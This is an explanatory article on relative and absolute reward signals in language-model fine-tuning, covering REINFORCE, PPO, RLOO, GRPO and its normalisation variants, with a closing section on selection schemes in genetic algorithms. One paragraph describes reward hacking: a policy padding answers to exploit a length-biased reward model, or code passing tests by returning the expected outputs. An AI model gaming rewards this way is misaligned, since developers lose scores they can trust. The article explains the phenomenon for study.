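# Relative and Absolute Reward Signals in the Fine-Tuning of Language Models

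## How fine-tuning turns scores into changes in a model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and it writes a response to a prompt by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Most of its ability comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of existing text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions helpfully or solving mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides fine-tuning into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning trains it to give answers that people like better. The third kind trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning often uses reinforcement learning, and the third kind always does. In reinforcement learning,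 the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Training can credit a response based on its own score (an absolute reward signal) or on how that score compares with the scores of other responses to the same prompt (a relative reward signal). Relative signals have become particularly popular for training models to reason.

### One training step

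Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a news article. Given that prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. A training step starts by sampling a group of $G$ attempts at the summary from the policy.

Each attempt goes to the scorer, which returns one number, the reward. From the rewards the algorithm computes a second number for each response, the advantage. Its sign decides whether the step raises or lowers the probability of that response, and its size decides how hard the step pushes. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, and the next step draws fresh samples from the slightly altered policy. (Real training steps handle many prompts at once and add up the pushes.)

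Training directly adjusts only the probabilities of responses the policy itself has produced, and nobody shows the model a better summary. Because all responses depend on the same parameters, making one more or less likely also shifts the probability of similar responses, including many that were never sampled.

### The policy-gradient update

The whole step fits in one formula, the policy-gradient update:

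$$\Delta\theta \;=\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change the step makes to them. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the overall step size. The prompt is $x$, the $i$-th response in the group is $y_i$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives that response to that prompt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest. The advantage $A_i$ multiplies this gradient. The parameters move along it if $A_i$ is positive and in the opposite direction if $A_i$ is negative. If $A_i$ is zero, the response has no effect.

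The logarithm corrects for how often each response is sampled. The gradient of $\log \pi$ equals the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, and a response with probability $\pi$ appears in samples in proportion to $\pi$, so the two factors cancel on average. Without the division, common responses would have more influence on the update just because they are sampled more often. With the division, and with the plain reward $r_i$ as the advantage, the average update points in the direction that raises the policy's expected reward fastest. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a family of update rules and named the family REINFORCE.

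### Why training subtracts a baseline

Using the plain reward is correct on average but works badly in practice. For example, a policy might have only two possible responses to a prompt, each with probability one half, and a scorer might give the worse one 10 and the better one 11. Because both scores are large and positive, the update raises the probability of whichever response the policy samples. The probabilities must sum to one, so when the policy samples the worse response, the update lowers the probability of the better one.

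A simple example is a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of the better response (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other's). At even odds, the gradient of the log-probability is +½ for the better response and −½ for the worse. Ignoring the learning rate, a step that samples the better response moves the parameter by 11 × ½ = +5.5, and a step that samples the worse one moves it by 10 × (−½) = −5. The average is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but each step is at least twenty times that size and half of them go the wrong way. If 10.5 is subtracted from both rewards, the better response gives 0.5 × ½ = +0.25 and the worse gives −0.5 × (−½) = +0.25, which removes the noise without changing the average.

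The number 10.5 is a baseline. In a realistic policy with countless responses, a baseline reduces the noise without eliminating it, and it still leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ therefore averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a baseline changes the average update by the baseline times this average, which is zero. The baseline may differ from prompt to prompt, but it must not depend on which response the policy drew, a condition Williams included in the definition of REINFORCE. Williams's analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, and much of the later history of these methods consists of different ways of choosing one.

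### Where four methods get the baseline

The simplest baseline to subtract from a reward is the running average of all rewards seen so far in training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE for language models in this form, treating the entire response as one action with one reward. The weakness of this baseline is that it is the same for every prompt. Nearly all responses to an easy prompt score above the average, so training makes them more likely, while it makes nearly all responses to a hard prompt less likely.

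Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline by training a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. In a language model, the critic makes a new prediction at every token (a word or fragment of a word), so tokens in the same response can receive different advantages. A solution that goes wrong halfway can in principle lose credit only from that point on. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and it later became the standard choice for fine-tuning with human feedback.

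The critic takes a lot of memory because it is usually about as large as the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once under PPO. The critic is also hard to train well, because the scorer normally rates only the finished response, and the critic must estimate the value of every earlier token from that one score. In their experiments on Llama and Pythia models, plain policy-gradient training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and PPO did best at the setting that relied least on the critic's intermediate predictions. They argue that this is because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the unstable updates that PPO was designed to prevent seldom occur.

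REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, drops the critic and uses the group. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, pointed out that when a policy has produced several samples for the same input, the others can serve as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The baseline for each response excludes that response's own reward, so Williams's condition holds. The baseline is now specific to the prompt, but it requires extra sampling. Ahmadian and colleagues applied RLOO to language models and found that it outperformed PPO on every dataset and model they tried.

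Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group mean includes the response's own reward, which is harmless even though it appears to breach Williams's condition. Lambert shows that the reward minus the group mean equals the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, so for a fixed group size the only effect is a slightly smaller step. The kind of argument that justifies subtracting a baseline does not justify the division.

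The DeepSeekMath team trained on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH. GRPO usually gives every token of a response the same advantage. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) identifies this as the main drawback of removing the critic, because the group baseline cannot assign credit within a response. An unnecessary step in a correct solution is therefore reinforced as much as the decisive step.

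The table shows the advantages for two pairs of rewards, assuming a running average of 8 for REINFORCE and a critic that always predicts 10.2 for PPO.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Rewards 10 and 11 | Rewards 10 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | running average over training | +2, +3 | +2, +6 |
| PPO | learned critic | −0.2, +0.8 | −0.2, +3.8 |
| RLOO | mean of the other responses | −1, +1 | −4, +4 |
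| GRPO | mean of the group, then division by its spread | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

REINFORCE and RLOO differ only in the baseline, so they produce the same average update over many samples even though their rows look very different. GRPO's last entry is unusual because the advantages have not changed even though the gap has grown from one point to four.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

PPO and GRPO can take several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, and clipping limits how far the policy moves during those steps. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. Schulman and colleagues suggest a fraction of 20%. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their fine-tuning runs.

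The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight (0.04 in DeepSeekMath). According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models now leave the penalty out.

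### Where the reward comes from

None of the formulas above depends on what produced the reward. In practice, rewards come from two main sources, and their numbers mean different kinds of things.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to imitate human preferences. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training fits the network's scores to those choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give the usual statistical model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $w$ to response $l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the responses' scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under this model, a response that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding 100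 to the score of every response to a prompt would fit the human choices equally well. The level of the scores is therefore arbitrary, and a 10 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as a 10 on another. This is a good reason to compare responses within a prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* offers it in support of GRPO.

A verifier is a program that checks correctness, for instance by matching a final answer against the known one or by running code against tests. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes such rewards as accuracy indicators from a rule-based system, typically 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Since a reward of 1 means a correct answer whatever the prompt, the argument that reward levels are arbitrary does not apply to verifiers. The remaining reason to use comparison is that it reduces noise.

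The scores from either source can differ from what its designers wanted to measure. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce responses that score higher without being better. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy under optimisation may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving, and Lambert calls the reward in preference training "at best a proxy objective". In a familiar case, a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher whatever they contain. Length is then a reward quirk, a feature that raises the reward without raising the quality, and the policy can exploit it by padding its answers. Verifiers have quirks as well. For example, a program that must pass five tests can pass by returning the five expected outputs. The update cannot distinguish these cases from real improvement, because it depends on the scorer only through the single number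 $A_i$.

In the example with rewards of 10 and 11, the extra point might reflect a clearer explanation or three sentences of padding. REINFORCE with a running average of 8 gives the two responses +2 and +3, so it reinforces both and slightly favors the second. GRPO gives them −1 and +1. Vojnovic and Yun show that for a group of two, GRPO's result depends only on which reward was higher, so a gap of a hundredth of a point would have had the same effect. What changes in a model when training credits a response for beating the others in its group rather than for its own score?

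## What makes a reward signal relative

A relative reward signal can measure how many points a response scores above the others in its group, how large that margin is relative to the spread of the group's scores, or only whether the response scores higher. Each measure discards different information about the rewards. Suppose a reward model gives a group of four summaries scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10.

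### Six forms and what they ignore

The absolute form subtracts a fixed reference $b$ that does not depend on the group, so $A_i = r_i - b$. With a pass mark of 5, the four summaries receive −4, −3, −2 and +5. Any change to the rewards changes these numbers. If the reward model added 100 to every score, the step would strongly push up the probability of all four summaries. The average update would stay the same, for the reason given earlier about baselines, but each step would be much noisier. For 0/1 rewards, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses $A_i = 2r_i - 1$, which gives +1 to a correct response and −1 to a wrong one, regardless of the other responses in the group.

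Centring subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4, so they become −3, −2, −1 and +6. Adding 100 to every reward also adds 100 to the mean, so the centred rewards stay the same. Multiplying every reward by ten still makes the update ten times larger.

Spread scaling, the form in the original GRPO, divides the centred rewards by the group's standard deviation, here about 3.54, which gives about −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and +1.70. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so it cancels, and adding a constant to every reward cancels as before. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trains a model to simulate online shoppers, proves this to settle whether a failed response should score zero or a negative number. When only two rewards are possible, that choice doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

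Mean scaling divides the centred rewards by the group's mean reward, which gives −0.75, −0.50, −0.25 and +1.50. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) designed it for 0/1 rewards only. Here too, multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged, but adding a constant changes them and can reverse their signs. Subtracting 11 from every reward in the example makes the mean −7 and the advantages +0.43, +0.29, +0.14 and −0.86, so training would discourage the best summary. Mean scaling therefore needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which a reward model does not supply.

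A rank reward replaces each score with its position in the group, counted from the bottom. The positions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which become −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5 after centring. Any change to the scores that keeps their order, even replacing the 10 with 1,000, leaves the update unchanged. Ranking switches the third summary's advantage from negative to positive. Its reward of 3 is below the mean because the fourth summary's high score raises the mean, but it ranks above two of the four summaries.

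A pairwise win reward is the share of the other responses that a response beats, so the rewards in this group are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If the comparisons come from scores, this is the rank reward on another scale. When a judge compares two texts directly, the verdicts may not come from scores, and they can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A).

| Form | Advantage | Rewards 1, 2, 3, 10 | Changes that leave the update the same |
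|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference of 5 | $r_i - 5$ | −4, −3, −2, +5 | none |
| Centring | $r_i - \bar r$ | −3, −2, −1, +6 | shift |
| Spread scaling | $(r_i - \bar r)/\mathrm{std}(r)$ | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, +1.70 | shift, positive rescaling |
| Mean scaling | $(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$ | −0.75, −0.50, −0.25, +1.50 | positive rescaling |
| Rank reward, centred | rank − mean rank | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 | any order-preserving change |
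| Pairwise win, centred | win share − ½ | −0.50, −0.17, +0.17, +0.50 | any order-preserving change |

### Centring does not change the average update

The fixed reference and centring look like opposites in the table, but over many samples they train the model in the same direction. Write $g_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. The group mean contains the response's own reward with weight $1/G$ and each of the other rewards with weight $1/G$, so

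$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - \bar r)\,g_i\big] \;=\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}[r_i\,g_i] \;-\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}[r_j\,g_i]$$

The policy draws its responses independently, so if each reward depends only on its own response, $r_j$ is independent of $y_i$ and $\mathbb{E}[r_j\,g_i]$ splits into $\mathbb{E}[r_j]\,\mathbb{E}[g_i]$. The second factor is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The whole sum therefore vanishes, leaving the average update from the raw reward times $1 - 1/G$, the same constant factor that separates centring from RLOO.

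The proof fails without the condition on the rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that centring does change the objective when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as ranks and win shares do.

The proof also does not cover spread scaling, because the standard deviation depends on the response's own reward and does not factor out. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, accordingly identify division by the standard deviation as the only step in GRPO's advantage that changes the objective. This change can reverse the sign of a response's average advantage. Suppose the policy can give only the four summaries, each with probability ¼, and training samples groups of two. Under centring, the summary with reward 3 receives an average advantage of (3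 − 4)/2 = −0.5. Under spread scaling, the winner in each group gets +1 and the loser −1, and both get 0 in a tie. This summary beats half of the possible opponents and loses to a quarter of them, so its average advantage is +0.25. Spread scaling therefore initially makes the summary more likely, whereas centring makes it less likely over time.

### The best of a bad group

People often object to relative signals because they reinforce the best response in a bad group. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training an 8-billion-parameter model to rate two candidate solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct one higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise, depending on how wrong the ratings were. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a response that preferred the incorrect solution and received a reward of −1 had an advantage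 of +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of all responses were failures with a positive advantage.

The natural inference is that an absolute signal would not have reinforced these failures. Over many samples that is false. Imagine a policy that can give only two responses to a prompt, both wrong: a mild error with reward −1 and probability 7/8, and a gross error with reward −2 and probability 1/8. Its single parameter is again the log-odds, this time of the mild error. The gradient of the log-probability is then +1/8 for the mild error and −7/8 for the gross one. With the raw reward as the advantage, each sampled mild error moves the parameter by −1 × 1/8 = −0.125, and each sampled gross error moves it by −2 × (−7/8) = +1.75. The average is

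$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times(-0.125) + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 1.75 \approx +0.11$$

The mild error becomes more likely even though it never receives a positive advantage, because training penalises the gross error more and the probability taken from the gross error must go to other responses. Centring rewards in groups of eight gives the same average update multiplied by 7/8. Training on either signal increases the expected reward, so it favours the mild error, with a reward of −1, over the gross error, with a reward of −2. A designer who does not want training to prefer one failure over another has to give all failures the same reward.

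The two signals do differ in single groups. In this example, about 34% of groups of eight contain only mild errors. With centring, such a group produces no update because all its rewards are equal. With the raw reward, the same group makes the mild error less likely, which in this tiny policy makes the gross error more likely. A realistic policy has many other responses, some of them possibly correct, and the lost probability spreads over those as well. Whether such an update helps depends on which responses the group didn't sample.

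Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, used both PPO and GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it always failed. PPO, with a constant reward of −0.5, kept updating the model, and its responses grew longer. They trace this to the way PPO averages its loss over tokens, which makes the loss smaller for longer failed responses. GRPO's advantages were all zero, so only the KL penalty acted, and the responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The model could not learn to solve the problems from either signal, and both changes in length were side effects.

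Silent groups can matter a lot when groups are small. Nie and colleagues compared their fixed reference with a group-mean baseline on GSM8K, using a 9-billion-parameter model and 200 training steps.

| Responses per group | Fixed reference, $2r-1$ | Group mean with spread scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.8% | 28.4% |
| 8 | 85.8% | 81.7% |

The untrained model scored 25.5%. At four responses per group, 69% of the groups in one logged run of the group-mean method were silent. Nie and colleagues call this method DrGRPO, but the implementation divides by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of centring. The average updates also differed in size. The pass rate $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. At a pass rate of 25%, Nie and colleagues put the average update at 2.0 for the fixed reference and about 1.4 for the group mean, in units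 of the gradient of $p$. They argue that size does not explain the result, because another method, which has some signal in silent groups, reached 45.9% with average updates of only 1.0. The result does not contradict the proof, which concerns the average of one step from one policy, while a run consists of a few hundred noisy steps. The narrow gap at eight responses per group suggests that the problem is mostly limited to very small groups.

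Garg and colleagues fix the problem they describe by never letting the baseline fall below a threshold for correctness, which was 0 in their experiments. The failure in their example then receives −1 instead of +0.125. While a policy is so weak that every group mean falls below the threshold, the baseline is a fixed reference, with the same average direction as centring. Accuracy changed little compared with GRPO, falling by about 1.5 points on the kind of problem used in training and rising by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the other kind. After training on coding problems, average accuracy was 65.5% on coding and 61.7% on mathematics, against 67.1% and 60.2% for GRPO. After training on mathematics, it was 61.5% on mathematics and 47.2% on coding, against 63.0% and 47.0%.

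Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in the title of their paper, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They prove that among groups that are not silent, the centred advantage is on average too low for prompts with a pass rate below one half and too high for those above it. They also state that this bias does not exist when all groups are included. If silent groups count as zeros, the centred advantage in groups of eight averages 7/8 of the difference between a response's reward and the policy's average, for every response to every prompt. This is the same constant factor as in the proof. For example, at a pass rate of 10%, a correct response is 0.9 better than the policy's average, and its centred advantage averages 0.9 × 7/8, or about 0.79.

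### The gap between right and wrong answers

For 0/1 rewards, the forms differ only in how far apart they place correct and incorrect responses. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Centring gives a correct response $1-p$ and an incorrect one $-p$, so the gap between them is always 1. Spread scaling divides both values by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which makes the gap $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Mean scaling divides both centred values by $p$, which makes the gap $1/p$.

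| Pass rate $p$ | Centring | Spread scaling | Mean scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

Every advantage equals the gap times $r_i - p$, so the gap multiplies the prompt's whole update, and the average update is the gap times $\nabla_\theta p$. Within one prompt, the division therefore changes only the size of the update, unlike in the example with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Across prompts, it determines which ones count for more, and so what training maximises overall. The three gaps are the derivatives of $p$, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ and $\log p$, so centring raises the average pass rate, spread scaling raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (as Bay and Yearick note), and mean scaling raises the average of $\log p$.

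Mean scaling came from the logarithm. Ordinary supervised training maximises the log-probability of the right answer, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* aims to do the same for tasks in which a program can only check the answer. It starts from the theorem that the gradient of $\log p$ equals the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over correct responses alone. In a group of $G$ responses with $k$ correct, this means dividing by $k$ where REINFORCE divides by $G$. Subtracting the whole group's average $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ to reduce noise then gives exactly the mean-scaled advantage.

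Real groups are too small to produce the largest gaps in the table. With $k$ correct responses out of $G$, the gap is $G/\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ under spread scaling and $G/k$ under mean scaling. The largest possible gaps for a group of eight are therefore about 3.0 and 8, which occur when one response is correct. Most groups for a very hard prompt contain no correct response and produce no update, which lowers the average update further. At a pass rate of 1% and eight responses, the average mean-scaled update is about 6.8 times $\nabla_\theta p$ rather than 100 times. For spread scaling at a pass rate of 5%, Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight produce 54% of the large-group update.

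### Where GRPO comes to rest

With a KL penalty, training stops moving the policy when the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy comes to rest at

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. This combination of the reference model's probabilities with the reward is called logarithmic pooling. Vojnovic and Yun worked out the corresponding point for GRPO, leaving clipping aside. Let $a(y)$ be the average advantage that response $y$ receives in groups filled up by the policy itself. Every response that the policy still gives then satisfies

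$$\pi(y) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

The formula uses the advantage instead of the reward, and it replaces the exponential with a fraction that grows without limit as $a(y)$ approaches $\beta$. Any response that survives must have an average advantage below $\beta$.

With groups of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters, so $a(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from the policy minus the probability that it loses. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the reward part of the objective is then the same as in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that uses pairwise preferences instead of scores. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reference model gives the better one with probability 10%, and $\beta$ is 0.04. GRPO with groups of two ends with the better answer at about 96%, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 0.01. Standard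 training ends at almost 100% for a gap of 1 but at only 12.5% for a gap of 0.01. With very large groups, GRPO ends at about 99.9%, and the size of the gap still has no effect because, with only two answers, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap and cancels it.

Vojnovic and Yun trace GRPO's differences from standard training to two separate design choices. GRPO's penalty is meant to estimate the usual KL divergence, but at the stationary point its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Correcting the penalty restores the exponential form, with $a(y)$ in place of the reward. Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the reward. Making both changes recovers the standard form. These results have little bearing on the many recipes that omit the penalty, because nothing then counterbalances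 the reward.

### What published recipes use

Many recipes since 2025 have dropped spread scaling. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which keeps the centring but removes the division by the standard deviation. They argued that this division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small there. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a record for its size at the time. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, so the score does not isolate the effect of dropping the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues also train with centring alone.

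Other recipes take their statistics from the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts. The basic version of *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. In a large batch both numbers are nearly constant, so the signal is absolute. If a second prompt in the batch has rewards of 11, 12, 13 and 20, the batch mean is 9, and even the worst response to that prompt gets a positive advantage. The other version first subtracts each group's own mean, which gives both prompts −3, −2, −1 and +6, and then normalises over the batch. This signal is relative, but all groups now share one divisor. Adding a constant to one prompt's rewards still has no effect, but multiplying them by ten gives that prompt more weight. *SeeUPO* (2026), a method for training agents, includes a proof that a common divisor leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a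 divisor that varies by prompt breaks its guarantee of convergence.

Direct comparisons of the divisors have produced different results. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of response length between dividing within each group, dividing within each minibatch (a part of the batch) and not dividing at all. Mistral chose the minibatch version because of the objection about easy and hard questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division raised by an average of 0.06 an 8-billion-parameter model's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend products and other items, dividing within each group helped a 2-billion-parameter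 model, and the final recipe keeps it with 0/1 rewards.

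## Selection pressure and takeover time in evolutionary computation

Researchers in evolutionary computation solve problems by breeding candidate solutions on a computer. They were already arguing in the 1980s about whether to use raw scores, standardised scores or ranks, and they calculated how fast each option drives a population towards its best member. The best-known method in the field is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland developed in the 1960s. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, often strings of zeros and ones, and scores each one with a fitness function. In every generation, the algorithm picks parents, favouring fitter ones, and makes offspring from them through crossover, which swaps segments between two parents, and mutation, which changes bits at random.

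Selection pressure is the strength of that preference for fitter parents. According to *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996), very strong selection lets good but suboptimal individuals take over the population, which removes the variety needed for further progress, while very weak selection makes evolution too slow.

### Four ways to choose parents

Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, compared four selection schemes without crossover or mutation. The population has a constant size $n$. Let $P_t$ be the share of individuals in generation $t$ that have the highest fitness. Each scheme has its own rule for the next generation's share, $P_{t+1}$.

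Holland's original algorithm used proportionate selection, in which an individual's expected number of offspring is its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness $\bar f_t$:

$$P_{t+1} = P_t\,\frac{f_{\text{best}}}{\bar f_t}$$

In a large population where a quarter of the individuals have each of the fitness values 1, 2, 3 and 10, the mean fitness is 4. Fitness-proportionate selection then gives them 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 2.5 expected offspring, respectively. Subtracting one from each of these numbers gives the mean-scaled advantages when fitness is treated as the reward. Adding 100 to every fitness value nearly eliminates selection pressure, because the expected numbers of offspring then range only from 0.97 to 1.06. *Evolutionary Computing*, a set of lecture slides adapted from a textbook by Eiben and Smith, lists this sensitivity to shifts among the main problems of fitness-proportionate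 selection.

Linear ranking, which James Baker proposed in 1985, sorts the population by fitness. The expected number of offspring falls in a straight line from $c_0$ for the best individual to $2-c_0$ for the worst, where $c_0$ is a setting between 1 and 2. The rule for the best class is

$$P_{t+1} = c_0P_t - (c_0-1)P_t^2$$

With $c_0=2$, the four classes in the example expect 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 offspring per individual.

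Tournament selection draws $s$ individuals at random, copies the fittest of them, and repeats this until the next generation is full. A tournament produces a copy from outside the best class only if all $s$ entrants come from outside it, so

$$1-P_{t+1} = (1-P_t)^s$$

For tournaments of two, this becomes $P_{t+1}=2P_t-P_t^2$, which is the rule for linear ranking with $c_0=2$. Goldberg and Deb also found that when selection is weaker, with the fitter of two entrants winning only with probability $q$, the tournament has the same expected result as linear ranking with $c_0=2q$. Comparing random pairs therefore has the same effect, on average, as sorting the whole population. Goldberg and Deb prefer tournaments because they take fewer computing steps and are easy to run in parallel.

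Steady-state selection replaces individuals one at a time instead of a generation at a time. In Genitor, an algorithm that Darrell Whitley published in 1989, each birth has a parent chosen by linear ranking, and the offspring takes the place of the worst individual in the population. The best class cannot lose a member until it has filled the population, so its share after one birth is

$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \frac{1}{n}\left[c_0P-(c_0-1)P^2\right]$$

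An ordinary generation produces as many offspring as $n$ births. While the best class is small, each birth multiplies its share by about $1+c_0/n$, so $n$ births multiply it by about $e^{c_0}$. With $c_0=2$ the factor is 7.4, compared with 2 for an ordinary generation of binary tournaments. Even with $c_0=1$, when every individual is equally likely to be a parent, the factor is $e$, or about 2.7. The pressure then comes entirely from the deaths, because only the worst individuals die.

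### How long a takeover lasts

Goldberg and Deb define the takeover time $t^*$ as the number of generations in which selection alone turns one copy of the best individual into $n-1$ copies. For tournaments it follows from the update rule. The share outside the best class starts at $1-1/n$, and raising it to the power $s$ in every generation gives $(1-1/n)^{s^t}$ after $t$ generations. This falls to $1/n$ when $s^t$ is about $n\ln n$, so

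$$t^* \approx \frac{\ln n+\ln\ln n}{\ln s}$$

Under proportionate selection, the takeover time depends on the fitness function. In one of Goldberg and Deb's cases, $f(x)=x$ and the population starts out spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a takeover time of about $n\ln n-1$. The table uses Goldberg and Deb's approximations to compare the schemes for a population of 256.

| Scheme | Growth of a rare best class per generation | Takeover time, in generations |
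|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, $f(x)=x$ | 2 at first, then falling towards 1 | 1,419 |
| Linear ranking, $c_0=1.1$ | 1.1 | 111 |
| Linear ranking, $c_0=2$ | 2 | 10.5 |
| Tournaments of two | 2 | 10.5 |
| Tournaments of eight | 8 | 3.5 |
| Genitor, $c_0=2$ | 7.4 | 2.8 |

Proportionate selection and binary tournaments begin with equal pressure in this example. The best individual has a fitness of 1 and the population mean is ½, so its expected number of offspring is two under either scheme. Proportionate selection then weakens because it raises the mean. After $t$ generations the mean is $(t+1)/(t+2)$, and the best individual's expected number of offspring is only $1+1/(t+1)$. After ten generations that number is 1.09, and the best individual's copies make up about 4% of the population, compared with about 98% under binary tournaments. Proportionate selection spends nearly all of its 1,419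 generations separating the best individual from rivals that are almost as fit. A single tournament can decide between two such individuals because the fitter one wins however small the difference.

The takeover time of 1,419 generations is specific to this fitness function and does not apply to proportionate selection in general. Raising every fitness to the tenth power cuts the takeover time to 142 generations. With only two fitness values, the better being 1.5 times the other, the same equations give about 26 generations for a single copy of the better individual to take over a population of 200.

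Proportionate selection can also be far too fast. Suppose one individual has a fitness of 100 and the other 255 have a fitness of 1. The mean is about 1.39, so the fittest individual has an expected 72 offspring in the next generation, compared with two under a binary tournament. Mitchell describes both problems as typical of a single run. Early on, fitness varies widely and a few individuals multiply so quickly that the search stops exploring. Later, when all individuals are similar, evolution almost halts.

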